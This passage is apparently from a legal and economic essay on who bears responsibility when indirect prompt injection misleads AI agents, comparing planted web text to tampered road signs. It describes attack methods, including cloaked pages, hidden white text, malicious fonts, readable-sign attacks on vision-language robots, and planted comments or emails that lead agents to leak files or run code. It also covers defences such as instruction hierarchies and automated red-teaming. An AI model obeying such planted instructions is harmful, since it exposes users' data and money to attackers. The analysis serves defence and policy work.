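Cloaking weakens any duty based on notice. If a user complains that a page misled an agent, a host or regulator who opens the page in an ordinary browser will see the harmless version and may reasonably conclude that the agent made a mistake. To see the harmful version, an inspector would have to visit as an agent, from an address the server did not recognise as an inspector's. Franklin and colleagues add that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would give attackers another way to detect them. Honest hosts, however, could use the same information to send agents a cleaner page.

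An attacker generally needs control of the server to cloak a page, which means showing different content to different visitors. The owner of a malicious site and an intruder who has taken over an honest one both have this control. An intruder with only an editor's password usually changes the page for everybody. A commenter has even less control, because the host's software sends the comment to all readers. An email often has a single recipient, so there may be no other reader to notice anything odd.

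People and agents can still take different things from the same file. A page can hide text from people by making it white on a white background. Franklin and colleagues cite another method, in which a malicious font changes how a browser draws particular characters, so a visitor sees one sentence and the model receives another. They also cite a test on 280 web pages in which instructions placed in page code, including labels meant for screen readers, altered 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model. A host can find this kind of tampering by examining the file, but with cloaking, the host or inspector may receive a clean file.

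### Other evidence and earlier sightings

A driver who misses a stop sign can usually still see the junction, as the court in *Webee* pointed out. An automated car may also be able to use a map, the movement of other traffic, and its own earlier views of the sign. Agents can sometimes make similar checks. In Zscaler's test with the fake cryptocurrency site, no model accepted the fake when it could compare it with the genuine one. A break-in at a genuine site is the hardest case, because the altered page is the one a careful reader would normally use to check the others.

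An agent's other evidence is also less independent than a car's. It usually reaches the model as text in the context, just as the tampered text does, and the attacker may have written some of it too. The licence-key scammer, for example, had code repositories that led to the scam sites, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign normally can't edit the car's map.

Tests on commercial cars give some idea of how much earlier sightings of a sign help. Researchers had designed stickers that stop recognition software from detecting a sign, but had tested them mostly on academic software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published methods and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team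 designed each sticker to fool one of two openly available models and hoped it would also fool the car. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. With three methods and two models, that made 30 combinations. The team tested each one three times, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign on every run. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, the attack worked on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when their attacks were tested on unfamiliar software. One of the three methods had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test. Three runs at walking pace do not show what would happen in traffic, and the test measured what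 the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. In such a car, a sticker has to work from the first view until the car has passed, because a single correct detection stays in memory. Memory can only be part of the explanation, though, because the one car without it also resisted every sticker, and the only car that any sticker fooled had memory.

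The effect of memory can be worked out. Suppose an attack has a chance *x* of working at each sighting, and the car gets *m* independent sightings. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, which has a probability of xᵐ. Getting the car to accept a fake sign requires only one success, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. For ten sightings:

- A sticker that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each sighting succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
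- A fake sign that fools the car only 10% of the time at each sighting succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The fake sign is one-ninth as effective as the other attack at each sighting, but nearly twice as likely to succeed over ten sightings. Wang and colleagues plot the formulas for two to five sightings. At five, the fake sign would succeed 41% of the time and the other attack 59%, so the fake sign becomes the more likely to succeed somewhere between five and ten sightings.

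Real sightings are correlated, since a sticker that fools a camera from 30 metres will probably fool it from 29. If all ten sightings succeeded or failed together, the chances would go back to 90% and 10%. The true figures should lie between these and the figures for independent sightings. Memory of this kind never makes a real sign easier to hide or a fake one harder to plant, but the size of the effect depends on how much the car's view changes as it approaches.

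Wang and colleagues also applied a version of the formulas to success rates measured at different distances on academic software. When the attacker fully knew the software, accounting for memory cut the average success of one hiding method from 87.1% to 45.1%, and of another from 56.8% to 6.6%. They compared hiding with faking for one method, on software the attacker had not seen, and found that hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and faking 64.2%. They did not try fake signs on the four cars, so their reassuring result there covers only hiding, which memory makes harder.

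Most tampered input is closer to a fake sign than to a hidden one. The attacker adds an instruction or a false statement, which normally stays in the agent's context while it works. Reading more pages gives an agent more evidence against a false price, but also more chances to follow a planted command. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed 1.6% of injections. At that rate, an agent that met ten independent injections would have about a 15% chance of following at least one. Pages with injections are rare, so few agents would meet ten by accident, but an attacker could arrange it by filling the results for a particular search. Hiding a fact is harder, because the attacker would have to keep the agent from every page where the fact appears.

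### What a sign can say

Conventional sign-recognition software matches each sign to an entry on a fixed list, such as a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. If a sticker fools the software, it outputs a different entry or none. Engineers can decide in advance how the car should handle each error, for instance by having it disregard a 70 mph limit on a street mapped as residential. Some errors would still be dangerous, but no sticker can make this software output an order to drive to a particular address.

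Some newer robots do not have this limit. They use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and generates text. Ordinary control software then carries out the decision in that text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked four such systems by placing readable signs in view of the camera. As an example of the danger, they imagine a police officer sending a drone after a getaway car and someone on the ground holding up a sign with different orders. They say simpler perception systems are not vulnerable to this attack.

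Holding up a sign was often not enough. In one example, a driving system called DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, had to respond to pedestrians crossing the road. It correctly chose to stop when the sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed", but chose to go when the attackers slightly changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for the best combination of wording, colour, font, size and position. They tested each candidate on several images of a scene so that the finished sign would also work from viewpoints they had not tried.

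In simulation, the signs' highest success rates were 95.5% against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against DriveLM, and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87% of the time under varying light and viewing angles. They worked in English, Chinese, Spanish, and a mixture of English and Spanish.

These are best results on research systems, and the attackers could query the target model beforehand and knew the standing instructions its developer had given it. Wang and colleagues had no such access to the four cars, and they were hiding signs instead of adding them. The gap between 6.67% and these figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of language alone.

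The two studies' attacks differ in what they can achieve if they succeed. When a system chooses from a fixed list, its designer knows every possible output, while a model that reads free text can receive any instruction someone can write in a language it handles. A filter for known phrases would have to cover every such instruction.

Web pages, emails and shared documents consist mostly of free text, so content from all four origins normally lacks a fixed vocabulary. Restricting agents to a fixed list of messages would also make them much less useful. For example, an agent that accepted only a few dozen approved messages could not follow an installation guide.

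### When the reader fails

Road safety depends on competent drivers as well as well-kept signs, and California recently acted against a company whose cars were not reading the road well enough. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off state freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280. The DMV called the company's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

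Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

Waymo had already had a chance to fix the problem. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesperson said the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures, introduced after Waymo cars drove into construction zones on 18 May. In June, the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described cars driving past ramp-closure signs in the incidents that led to the recall, so in the spring, at least, the signs were up and the cars did not act on them.

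Another recall in November covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a lasting fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The second recall that day concerned police hand signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. A memory for signs may not help with an officer's gesture, which has no fixed position on the road and can change at any moment.

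The freeway order supports Franklin and colleagues' version of the comparison, since the DMV required the company behind the reader to prove that its cars could cope with roadworks. But the DMV controls Waymo's permit and does not run the freeways, so it would naturally direct its order at Waymo, whatever the state of the signs. Waymo also both builds the driving software and operates the fleet, so the order doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Nobody had tampered with the closures either, so the closest equivalent on the web is an agent that misreads an honest page, such as one that picks last year's price from a council page that also lists the current one.

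### Settings that resemble a road

A company's document store is fairly similar to a road. One organisation runs it and decides who can edit each file, and colleagues who open a document normally see the same text. If an agent acts on a tampered file, someone can report the file and someone else can correct it, so a duty to repair after notice would make sense. The company's inbox is less like a road because outsiders write most of what arrives there. An agent that treats incoming mail and internal policy documents the same way loses much of the protection that the company's control over editing provides.

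Official registers can resemble road signs even more closely, because many of their entries have a set format. If the software accepts only numbers in the speed limit field of a digital traffic order, that field could hold a wrong number but not an instruction. A council could publish its bin-collection prices in the same way. Registers also hold free text, such as names and descriptions supplied by applicants, where an attacker could put instructions. The protection depends on the agent's software passing on only the fields that the task requires.

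Managed platforms, such as app stores, marketplaces and code-hosting sites, are like roads where the authority supervises signs put up by strangers. The operator is easy to identify and can remove a listing or close an account. It also has experience blocking dangerous contributions, such as text that would run as code in other visitors' browsers (cross-site scripting). Sentences are harder to police than code, because they can influence a reader without being false or giving an obvious command. In the simulated shopping study, a seller's text sharply raised approvals of its product without changing any of the listed facts, and a platform that screened for false statements or obvious commands might well have let it through.

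The open web is the least like a road. Anyone can set up a site, the owner may be the attacker, and the page may show different content to different visitors. An agent that follows a search result to an unfamiliar site is much like a driver who follows a hand-painted sign up a private track. A duty to keep pages safe could still help when contributors or intruders have altered an honest owner's site. It would do little about sites built to deceive, whose owners would ignore the duty and might be impossible to find.

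A single task can take an agent through all of these settings. A purchasing agent might read its employer's spending policy, look up a supplier in an official register, compare prices on a marketplace, and then open the supplier's website. A different party controls the text at each step, and all of it ends up in the same context.

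## Grounds for assigning responsibility

When an agent that has read text from several parties pays a thief, "who is responsible" can mean three things: who is to blame for the loss, who had a duty to take precautions against it, and who is liable, meaning who has to pay. The answers often differ. In *Webee*, whoever removed the stop sign was to blame for its absence, the state had the duty to maintain it, and the injured family bore the loss. An employer may be liable for an employee's careless driving even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Gorringe*, there was a duty but no liability to the injured driver.

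With tampered input, blame is usually the easiest of the three to assign, because somebody planted the text on purpose. But that person is often unknown, out of reach or unable to pay, and won't take precautions against their own attack. Others must therefore take on the duties, and also the liability unless the victim is to bear the loss. Blame is also a poor guide to dividing liability among them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that if liability followed culpability, the companies that design and run agents could try to escape it by citing the agent's autonomy.

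### Whether the attacker has committed a crime

Defacing a stop sign is an offence no matter who was meant to read it. But site operators placed most of the known web injections on pages they were entitled to write. To convict such an operator of hacking, a prosecutor needs a law that covers the text's effect on somebody's computer. In the United States, the main candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the federal anti-hacking law, which also lets victims sue.

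Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, applied the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an invented case. The founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars will read them as speed limit signs, and one of the cars crashes and injures someone. The Act forbids knowingly transmitting "information" or a "command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The sign arguably transmits information to the car, and courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at stake, once applying it to someone who jammed an emergency dispatcher's radio. But the founder did not get past any security measure, and it is a stretch to call altering a sign a transmission. Calo and colleagues thought the two arguments might be equally strong. They also worried that a conviction could make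 it a crime to wear make-up to fool a facial recognition camera, since that does much the same thing to a computer.

In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed another part of the Act, the ban on accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had searched a police database in exchange for money. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that the officer had not broken the Act because he was allowed into that database, whatever his reasons.

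Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions gets past a gate of this kind. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, an illegal attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data, and the database carries them out. But this argument mainly concerns people who type into the chatbot themselves, while someone who plants text on a web page never touches the agent. Albert, Penney and Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, think there is a reasonable case that planting such text also violates the Act, but note that it is the user who accesses anything, and the user has been duped and intends no crime. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, reaches a similar conclusion from *Van Buren*, reasoning that nobody passes through a closed gate when the attacker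 writes on their own page and the agent reads it with valid permissions.

An August 2026 decision may make the difficulty worse. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, and a district court had barred the agent from the site in March. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the appeals court lifted the ban because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The case involved no attacker, and the court ruled only on a preliminary order. But if an agent's access counts as its user's, it will be harder to show that a stranger who wrote a web page accessed anything.

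The ban on transmitting harmful commands does not depend on access, so it may suit these attacks better. It could cover text that makes an agent delete a database, like the text Unit 42 found on the web. It is less likely to cover a leak like EchoLeak because, as Albert and colleagues explain, courts generally do not count disclosing information as damage. It is also unsettled whether an English sentence on a web page is a "command".

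Courts can also use other laws against prompt injection. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes what appears to be the first American ruling to punish an injection aimed at a court. A man representing himself in Connecticut hid white text on a white background in his motions, telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. The judge, reading on paper, noticed odd gaps and found the text. In August 2026, he took away the man's right to file electronically. In May, a Brazilian tribunal had fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for a similar trick. Both courts could act easily because the offenders' names were on the documents.

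The licence-key scam looks like ordinary fraud, provided a court accepts that deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user. But the victim still has to find the scammer, and clearer criminal law would not help with that.

Broadening the hacking law could also put researchers at legal risk. The Act has no exemption for research, and *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that people who test commercial AI systems by attacking them probably run the same legal risk as other security researchers. But Calo and colleagues warned that if the law is read narrowly, so that tricking a machine is not hacking, the company that sold the machine may conclude that it has no duty to make it hard to trick. They suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat poor resistance to known tricks as an unfair practice in itself. A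 company's duty would then not depend on whether its attacker had committed a crime.

### Crimes a careless party should have expected

A company that left its agent exposed may argue that the criminal caused the loss. That defence usually fails when the risk of such a crime is the reason the company's conduct was careless. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and he had to pay for the jewellery a thief took. By contrast, in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, since it did not know that people had been getting in and lighting fires. The American decisions on missing stop signs likewise depend largely on whether the defendant had notice of the problem.

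Anyone who lets an agent both read email from strangers and send files to outside addresses is in a position like the decorator's. Security specialists have warned about that combination for years, and Khanna quotes OpenAI's own statement of December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". The statement makes attacks foreseeable and suggests that no developer can promise to stop them all, so a duty of reasonable care would have to include limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. The owner of a small forum who has never heard of prompt injection is more like the owner of the cinema.

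Much depends on how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. No developer can predict which sentence will mislead its model next year. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the argument that it is enough to foresee failures of a general type, and accepts it as a reason for some duty of care. But if the developer, the deployer and the host could all foresee attacks of this type, foreseeability cannot be used to divide the loss among them. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is unpredictable. That doubt is weaker when someone tampers with the input, because that crime is predictable even when the agent's response is not.

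Khanna proposes that deployers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection, modelled on the treatment of SQL injection. In 2003, the clothing company Guess settled FTC charges that it had failed to protect customers against that attack. The analogy is imperfect because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent fix. A company that suffers a SQL injection attack has probably skipped a known fix, while a successful prompt injection is weaker evidence of carelessness.

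### One loss, three candidates

The usual grounds for assigning responsibility can conflict, as an invented case shows. A two-person travel agency uses an agent, built by a large developer, to answer customers' questions and manage bookings. A customer asks about visas, and the agent opens a travellers' forum that a volunteer runs at a loss. An hour earlier, a stranger posted a comment there telling AI assistants to email the customer's booking file to an outside address. The agent does so, and an untraceable thief uses the passport details in the file to take out a loan.

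If responsibility follows control over the content, it falls on the volunteer, the only one of the three who could have deleted the comment. But the volunteer had an hour to find it, nobody had reported it, and the volunteer had no say in whether agents visited the forum or what they could do afterwards. Control over content is a good reason to require someone to remove tampered text once notified, but a much weaker reason to make the volunteer pay for the loan.

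Control over the agent's powers is a ground for holding responsible both the agency, which let one agent read the open web and send out customer files, and the developer, which decided what the agent could do without asking. Yao's framework relies heavily on this ground. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, setting the goal but not the means. Liability should therefore fall mainly on those who let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. The man would share it if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to pay.

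Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to ask four things about the harmful step:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful step as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk line, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without confirmation?

None of Yao's cases involves tampered input, and if the questions are applied to it, the legal category depends on how plausible a lie the attacker wrote. Emailing a booking file to a stranger has nothing to do with visas, so Yao would class it as "autonomous drift". The user's liability would then end, and the developer's would follow from product law. In the licence-key scam, buying a licence looked like a way to fix the error message, so Yao would treat the payment as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal and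 look at who controlled the agent's powers. Both categories place responsibility mainly on the people who built or configured the agent, so the outcomes may not differ much. But the framework has no clear place for the volunteer, and "drift" is a misleading name for a goal that somebody planted. The log would be useful in either case, because it would show the forum comment entering the context just before the agent sent the email.

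Control has another drawback as a test. Kolt cites the warning that if only those who control an agent are liable for it, operators can avoid liability by not controlling it. Courts should therefore ask what control a party could reasonably have had. A California law, AB 316, blocks a related defence. Yao explains that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy alone. The law does not settle how those defendants should share the loss, and it does not cover the volunteer, who did none of these things.

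Knowledge is split among the three. The developer knows from its tests how often the model follows planted instructions, the agency knows which files the agent can reach, and the volunteer knows how much spam the forum gets. None of them knew about this comment. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer would be better off not running the tests, so constructive notice has to count too. Kolt identifies a similar problem with expecting more care from experts. A stricter standard for agents built for one field, such as law or medicine, could lead large developers to avoid making them and leave the work to companies with fewer resources for safety.

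Another common view is that whoever profits from an activity should bear its losses. This would spare the volunteer, who pays for the server and gains nothing from the agent's visit, but would place more responsibility on a marketplace that takes commission on agents' purchases, even though both are content hosts. However, benefiting from an activity may have little to do with being able to prevent its losses. The customer also benefited from a quick answer about visas but could have done nothing to stop the theft.

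Only the developer can easily pay. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards, taking into account what the party knew and what it could change in the agent. The developer meets both criteria if it is rich and could have fixed the problem. The criteria conflict if the agency could have prevented the theft by turning off outgoing email but has no money to compensate the customer. Making the developer pay would help the customer but give the agency little reason to change its settings. A party's wealth is a reason to involve it in compensation, but it does not show that the party should have acted differently. When the liable party cannot pay, Yao suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, among other options.

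The last ground is cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, because that party will then prevent whatever is worth preventing. Here it is probably the agency, which could have required its own approval before any file left the company, or the developer, which could have made that the default. The volunteer would have had to check comments around the clock. Courts rarely have figures for such comparisons, so in a 1972 article Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested asking who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. That is probably the developer for an agent's default settings and the agency for the choice of which files to connect.

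### When several parties' efforts count

The idea of a single least-cost avoider works best when one party's precaution can replace another's. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three ways efforts can combine, illustrated by the defence of a city. Security depends on *total effort* if the strength of a wall depends on all its builders' work, on the *weakest link* if attackers can come over at the lowest point, and on the *best shot* if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

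All three patterns can apply to agents. The security of an agent that reads 20 sites depends on the least secure of them, so the weakest-link pattern applies to hosts. The forum's filter, the model's training and the agency's restrictions on email work more like total effort, since each stops some of the attacks that get past the others. If one precaution stops every attack the others would stop, only the best precaution matters.

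In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs it *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. With total effort, the probability that the system works is *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂). The first party adds effort until the last unit is only just worth its cost:

*v*₁*P*′(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *c*₁

*P*′ is the increase in that probability from one more unit of effort. But the second party gains from it too, so if the first party's effort is the cheaper, the best level for both together satisfies:

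(*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *c*₁

The first party stops too early because it ignores *v*₂. Unless the two parties have the same ratio of benefit to cost, the one with the higher ratio does all the work and the other free rides. The party doing the work may not be the one that can do it at the lowest cost. A bank with a lot to lose might build its own filter even though the agent's developer could have built one for less. Varian's solution is to fine the party with the lowest cost whenever the system fails, by an amount equal to the other party's loss. The fine makes that party account for *v*₂ and amounts to the least-cost avoider rule. Varian notes, citing the economist Steven Shavell, that the rule is correct only in rather special circumstances, one of which is total effort.

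When security depends on the weakest link, every party has to make an effort, and none gains by doing more than the least careful one. Strict liability, which makes a party pay for a failure whether or not it was careless, does not work in this case if the payment goes to the other party. A party that is fully compensated for every failure has no reason to take care, and its carelessness is enough to cause one. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and a party pays for the other's loss only if it falls short of the standard. If the standard is right, each party does best by meeting it, as long as the other does too. The rule also works when security depends on the parties' total effort.

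When parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone with low costs, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone with high costs. The open web has a very large number of hosts, many as poorly resourced as the volunteer, so an agent will not be safe if its safety depends on every host being careful.

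### A worked example

Suppose attacks on one deployment of an agent have an expected loss of 100 if nobody takes precautions. The developer can spend 20 to cut the loss by 60%, the deployer can spend 8 to cut it by 50%, and the host can spend 30 to cut it by 30%. Each precaution reduces the loss that remains after the others, so if the developer and the deployer both act, the remaining loss is 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20. The total cost is what the parties spend plus the remaining loss.

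| Who acts | Spending | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Host | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Developer | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Deployer | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Developer and host | 50 | 28 | 78 |
| Deployer and host | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Developer and deployer | 28 | 20 | **48** |
| All three | 58 | 14 | 72 |

The total cost is lowest, at 48, when both the developer and the deployer act. Making only the deployer liable, as the cheapest single avoider, would lead it to act but would leave the total at 58. The deployer could reduce the total by paying the developer to act as well, since that would cost 20 and save 30. The deployer would need a contract and some way to check that the developer had done the work.

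Now suppose the law makes the developer and the deployer each pay half of the remaining loss. The deployer will act whatever the developer does. If the developer has acted, the deployer pays 8 + 10 = 18 by acting and 20 by doing nothing. If the developer hasn't, the deployer pays 33 by acting and 50 by doing nothing. Knowing this, the developer does nothing, because it would pay 20 + 10 = 30 by acting and only 25 by not acting. Its precaution would reduce the remaining loss by 30, but only 15 of that saving would go to the developer. The total cost is again 58. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability* (2014) describes the general problem that dividing strict liability in proportion to each party's contribution looks fair but can encourage free riding.

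The outcome improves if each party must pay for the whole loss whenever it skips its own precaution. If the deployer acts, the developer would owe 50 by doing nothing. Acting would cost it 20, or 40 if it also had to cover the remaining loss of 20, so it acts. If the developer acts, the deployer would owe 40 by doing nothing and at most 28 by acting, so it acts too. The total cost, including the remaining loss, is 48. The rule gives both parties the right incentives but doesn't guarantee compensation. Under an ordinary negligence rule, neither would owe the remaining 20 because both were careful, so the victim would bear it.

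The answer changes if the host is a marketplace that already screens its listings, which might be able to cut the loss by 70% for only 5. The best pair is then the host and the deployer, who spend 13 and leave a loss of 15, for a total of 28. Adding the developer's precaution would cost 20 and reduce the loss by only 9. But a developer usually sells the same agent for use on both well-run marketplaces and neglected forums, and may not be able to adjust its precautions to each.

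The example assumes that a court knows these costs and can tell who took which precaution. It also treats each precaution as all or nothing. In Varian's total-effort model, the party with the lowest cost should do all the work because it can always add more effort at the same unit cost. In the example, the deployer can take only one precaution, so the developer's more expensive precaution is also worth taking for the added protection.

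Multiplication assumes that the precautions fail independently. If the developer's precaution stopped every attack that the deployer's would stop, using both would leave a loss of 40 and a total cost of 68, so it would be better for the deployer to act alone, at a total cost of 58. A determined attacker would look for text that gets past both, so a second precaution probably saves less than the table suggests. The table also holds the number of attacks fixed. In another part of Varian's model, attackers give up if their costs are high enough relative to their gains, and precautions would then save more.

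The example assumes that everyone can pay what they owe. Suppose instead that the deployer's bill of 40 is a 4% chance of owing 1,000, and that its total assets are 100. Because it can lose at most 100, doing nothing costs it only 4 on average, so it will not spend 8 on prevention.

The assumption of a single deployment matters most for the developer, because better training or a safer default protects everyone who uses the agent. If the developer's cost of 20 covered ten similar deployments, it would come to 2 for each, and the best total would fall from 48 to 30. The developer would then act even if it had to pay only half the loss, because spending 2 per deployment would save it 15.

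## The agent developer's share

The developer's precautions protect everyone who uses its agent, but the model's weaknesses are shared just as widely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker does not have to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests.)

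### The argument and the objections

The developer chose a design that can confuse data with instructions. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, written in a personal capacity by a Microsoft employee who works on browser security, compares this to the early decision to let computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Sharing memory was convenient, but attackers learned to send data that the machine ran as a program, and processor makers later added features to keep the two apart. The author does not know whether a language model could separate data from instructions at all. The case for holding developers responsible for their choices is therefore strongest for what they connected their models to, such as mailboxes and payment cards.

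Only the company that trains the model can retrain it. A host can clean its own pages and a deployer can restrict an agent's tools, but neither can change how the model reacts to a sentence it reads. When one company trains the model and another builds the product, the second can choose a different model and add its own checks. Both companies can foresee the attacks, since developers now test for them and publish the results.

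Developers can limit the damage the flaw causes, for instance by shipping payment tools only with a spending limit. This weakens the defense that nobody knows how to remove the flaw and that liability would therefore punish developers for failing to do the impossible.

A company that sells only a model has a better defence because somebody else chose the agent's permissions. In the travel agency example, the agency connected the booking files and left outgoing email switched on. The defence is weaker for consumer products, where the developer usually decides which accounts an agent can connect to and which actions need the user's approval.

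Full liability might also keep useful agents off the market. A developer earns a subscription fee, which is less than the agent is worth to many of its users, so it might withdraw agents that do more good than harm if it had to pay for every loss. But according to text/plain, AI companies keep giving agents more power because each fears that a less cautious rival will win the market. A company that adds safeguards on its own may lose customers, and a rule that binds all companies removes that disadvantage. The risk of losing useful agents is therefore a much stronger objection to making developers pay for every loss than to making them pay when they skip an available precaution.

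### What developers promise and which reports they reject

The large developers agree that they cannot promise immunity. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people, and OpenAI expects to work on it for years. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that no model is completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it tries to design systems so that a successful injection does not harm customers.

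Agent developers disagree with outside researchers about what counts as a bug. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, does not pay for prompt injection as such, but pays if planted text makes a product do something harmful, such as unlock a door. Microsoft closed four findings about Copilot from the engineer John Russell. After he published them, the company said in January 2026 that it does not count a report as a vulnerability if no security boundary is crossed or the effects stay within the requesting user's own environment. Under OpenAI's safety reward programme, which opened in March 2026, a hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. This would exclude an attack that works one time in ten, although a criminal could send it to thousands of mailboxes.

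These rules make sense for deciding which reports to pay for, since engineers can't patch a sentence that fools a model as they would patch a line of code, but they are a poor guide to responsibility. In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters, for instance in a calendar invitation. Google took no action, saying the attack relied on social engineering, which normally means tricking a person. This attack tricked the model with text the person could not see.

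In February 2026, the security company LayerX showed that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop app to run an attacker's code on the user's computer, through extensions the user had installed. Anthropic declined to fix this, saying it fell outside its threat model because users choose the extensions and grant them permissions. That argument is fair for an expert who installs a programming tool, but less convincing for someone who only wanted help with a calendar, especially if the app gave no warning that one extension could pass text to another.

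A developer that rejects a security report has still been told about the problem. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes an attack that researchers reported to xAI, the developer of Grok, in June 2026. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page, the attacker could obtain the user's name, approximate location and conversation history. By late August, xAI had not acted, while Google had partly protected Gemini against the same method. Like a road authority that had known about a missing stop sign for two months, xAI would find it hard to argue that it needed more time.

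### Training and screening

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the method. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, then the user's request, then text from tools such as a browser. The researchers generated examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked instructions and trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the conflicting text. They also included examples without a conflict so the model would not learn to refuse everything.

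A model trained this way still fails on attacks unlike those in its training, so developers look for new ones. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises the text several times. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one of them, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The attacking model can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, so no host or deployer could run the same search as well. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later automated attacker, built partly because OpenAI's newest models had already reached top scores on the usual robustness tests.

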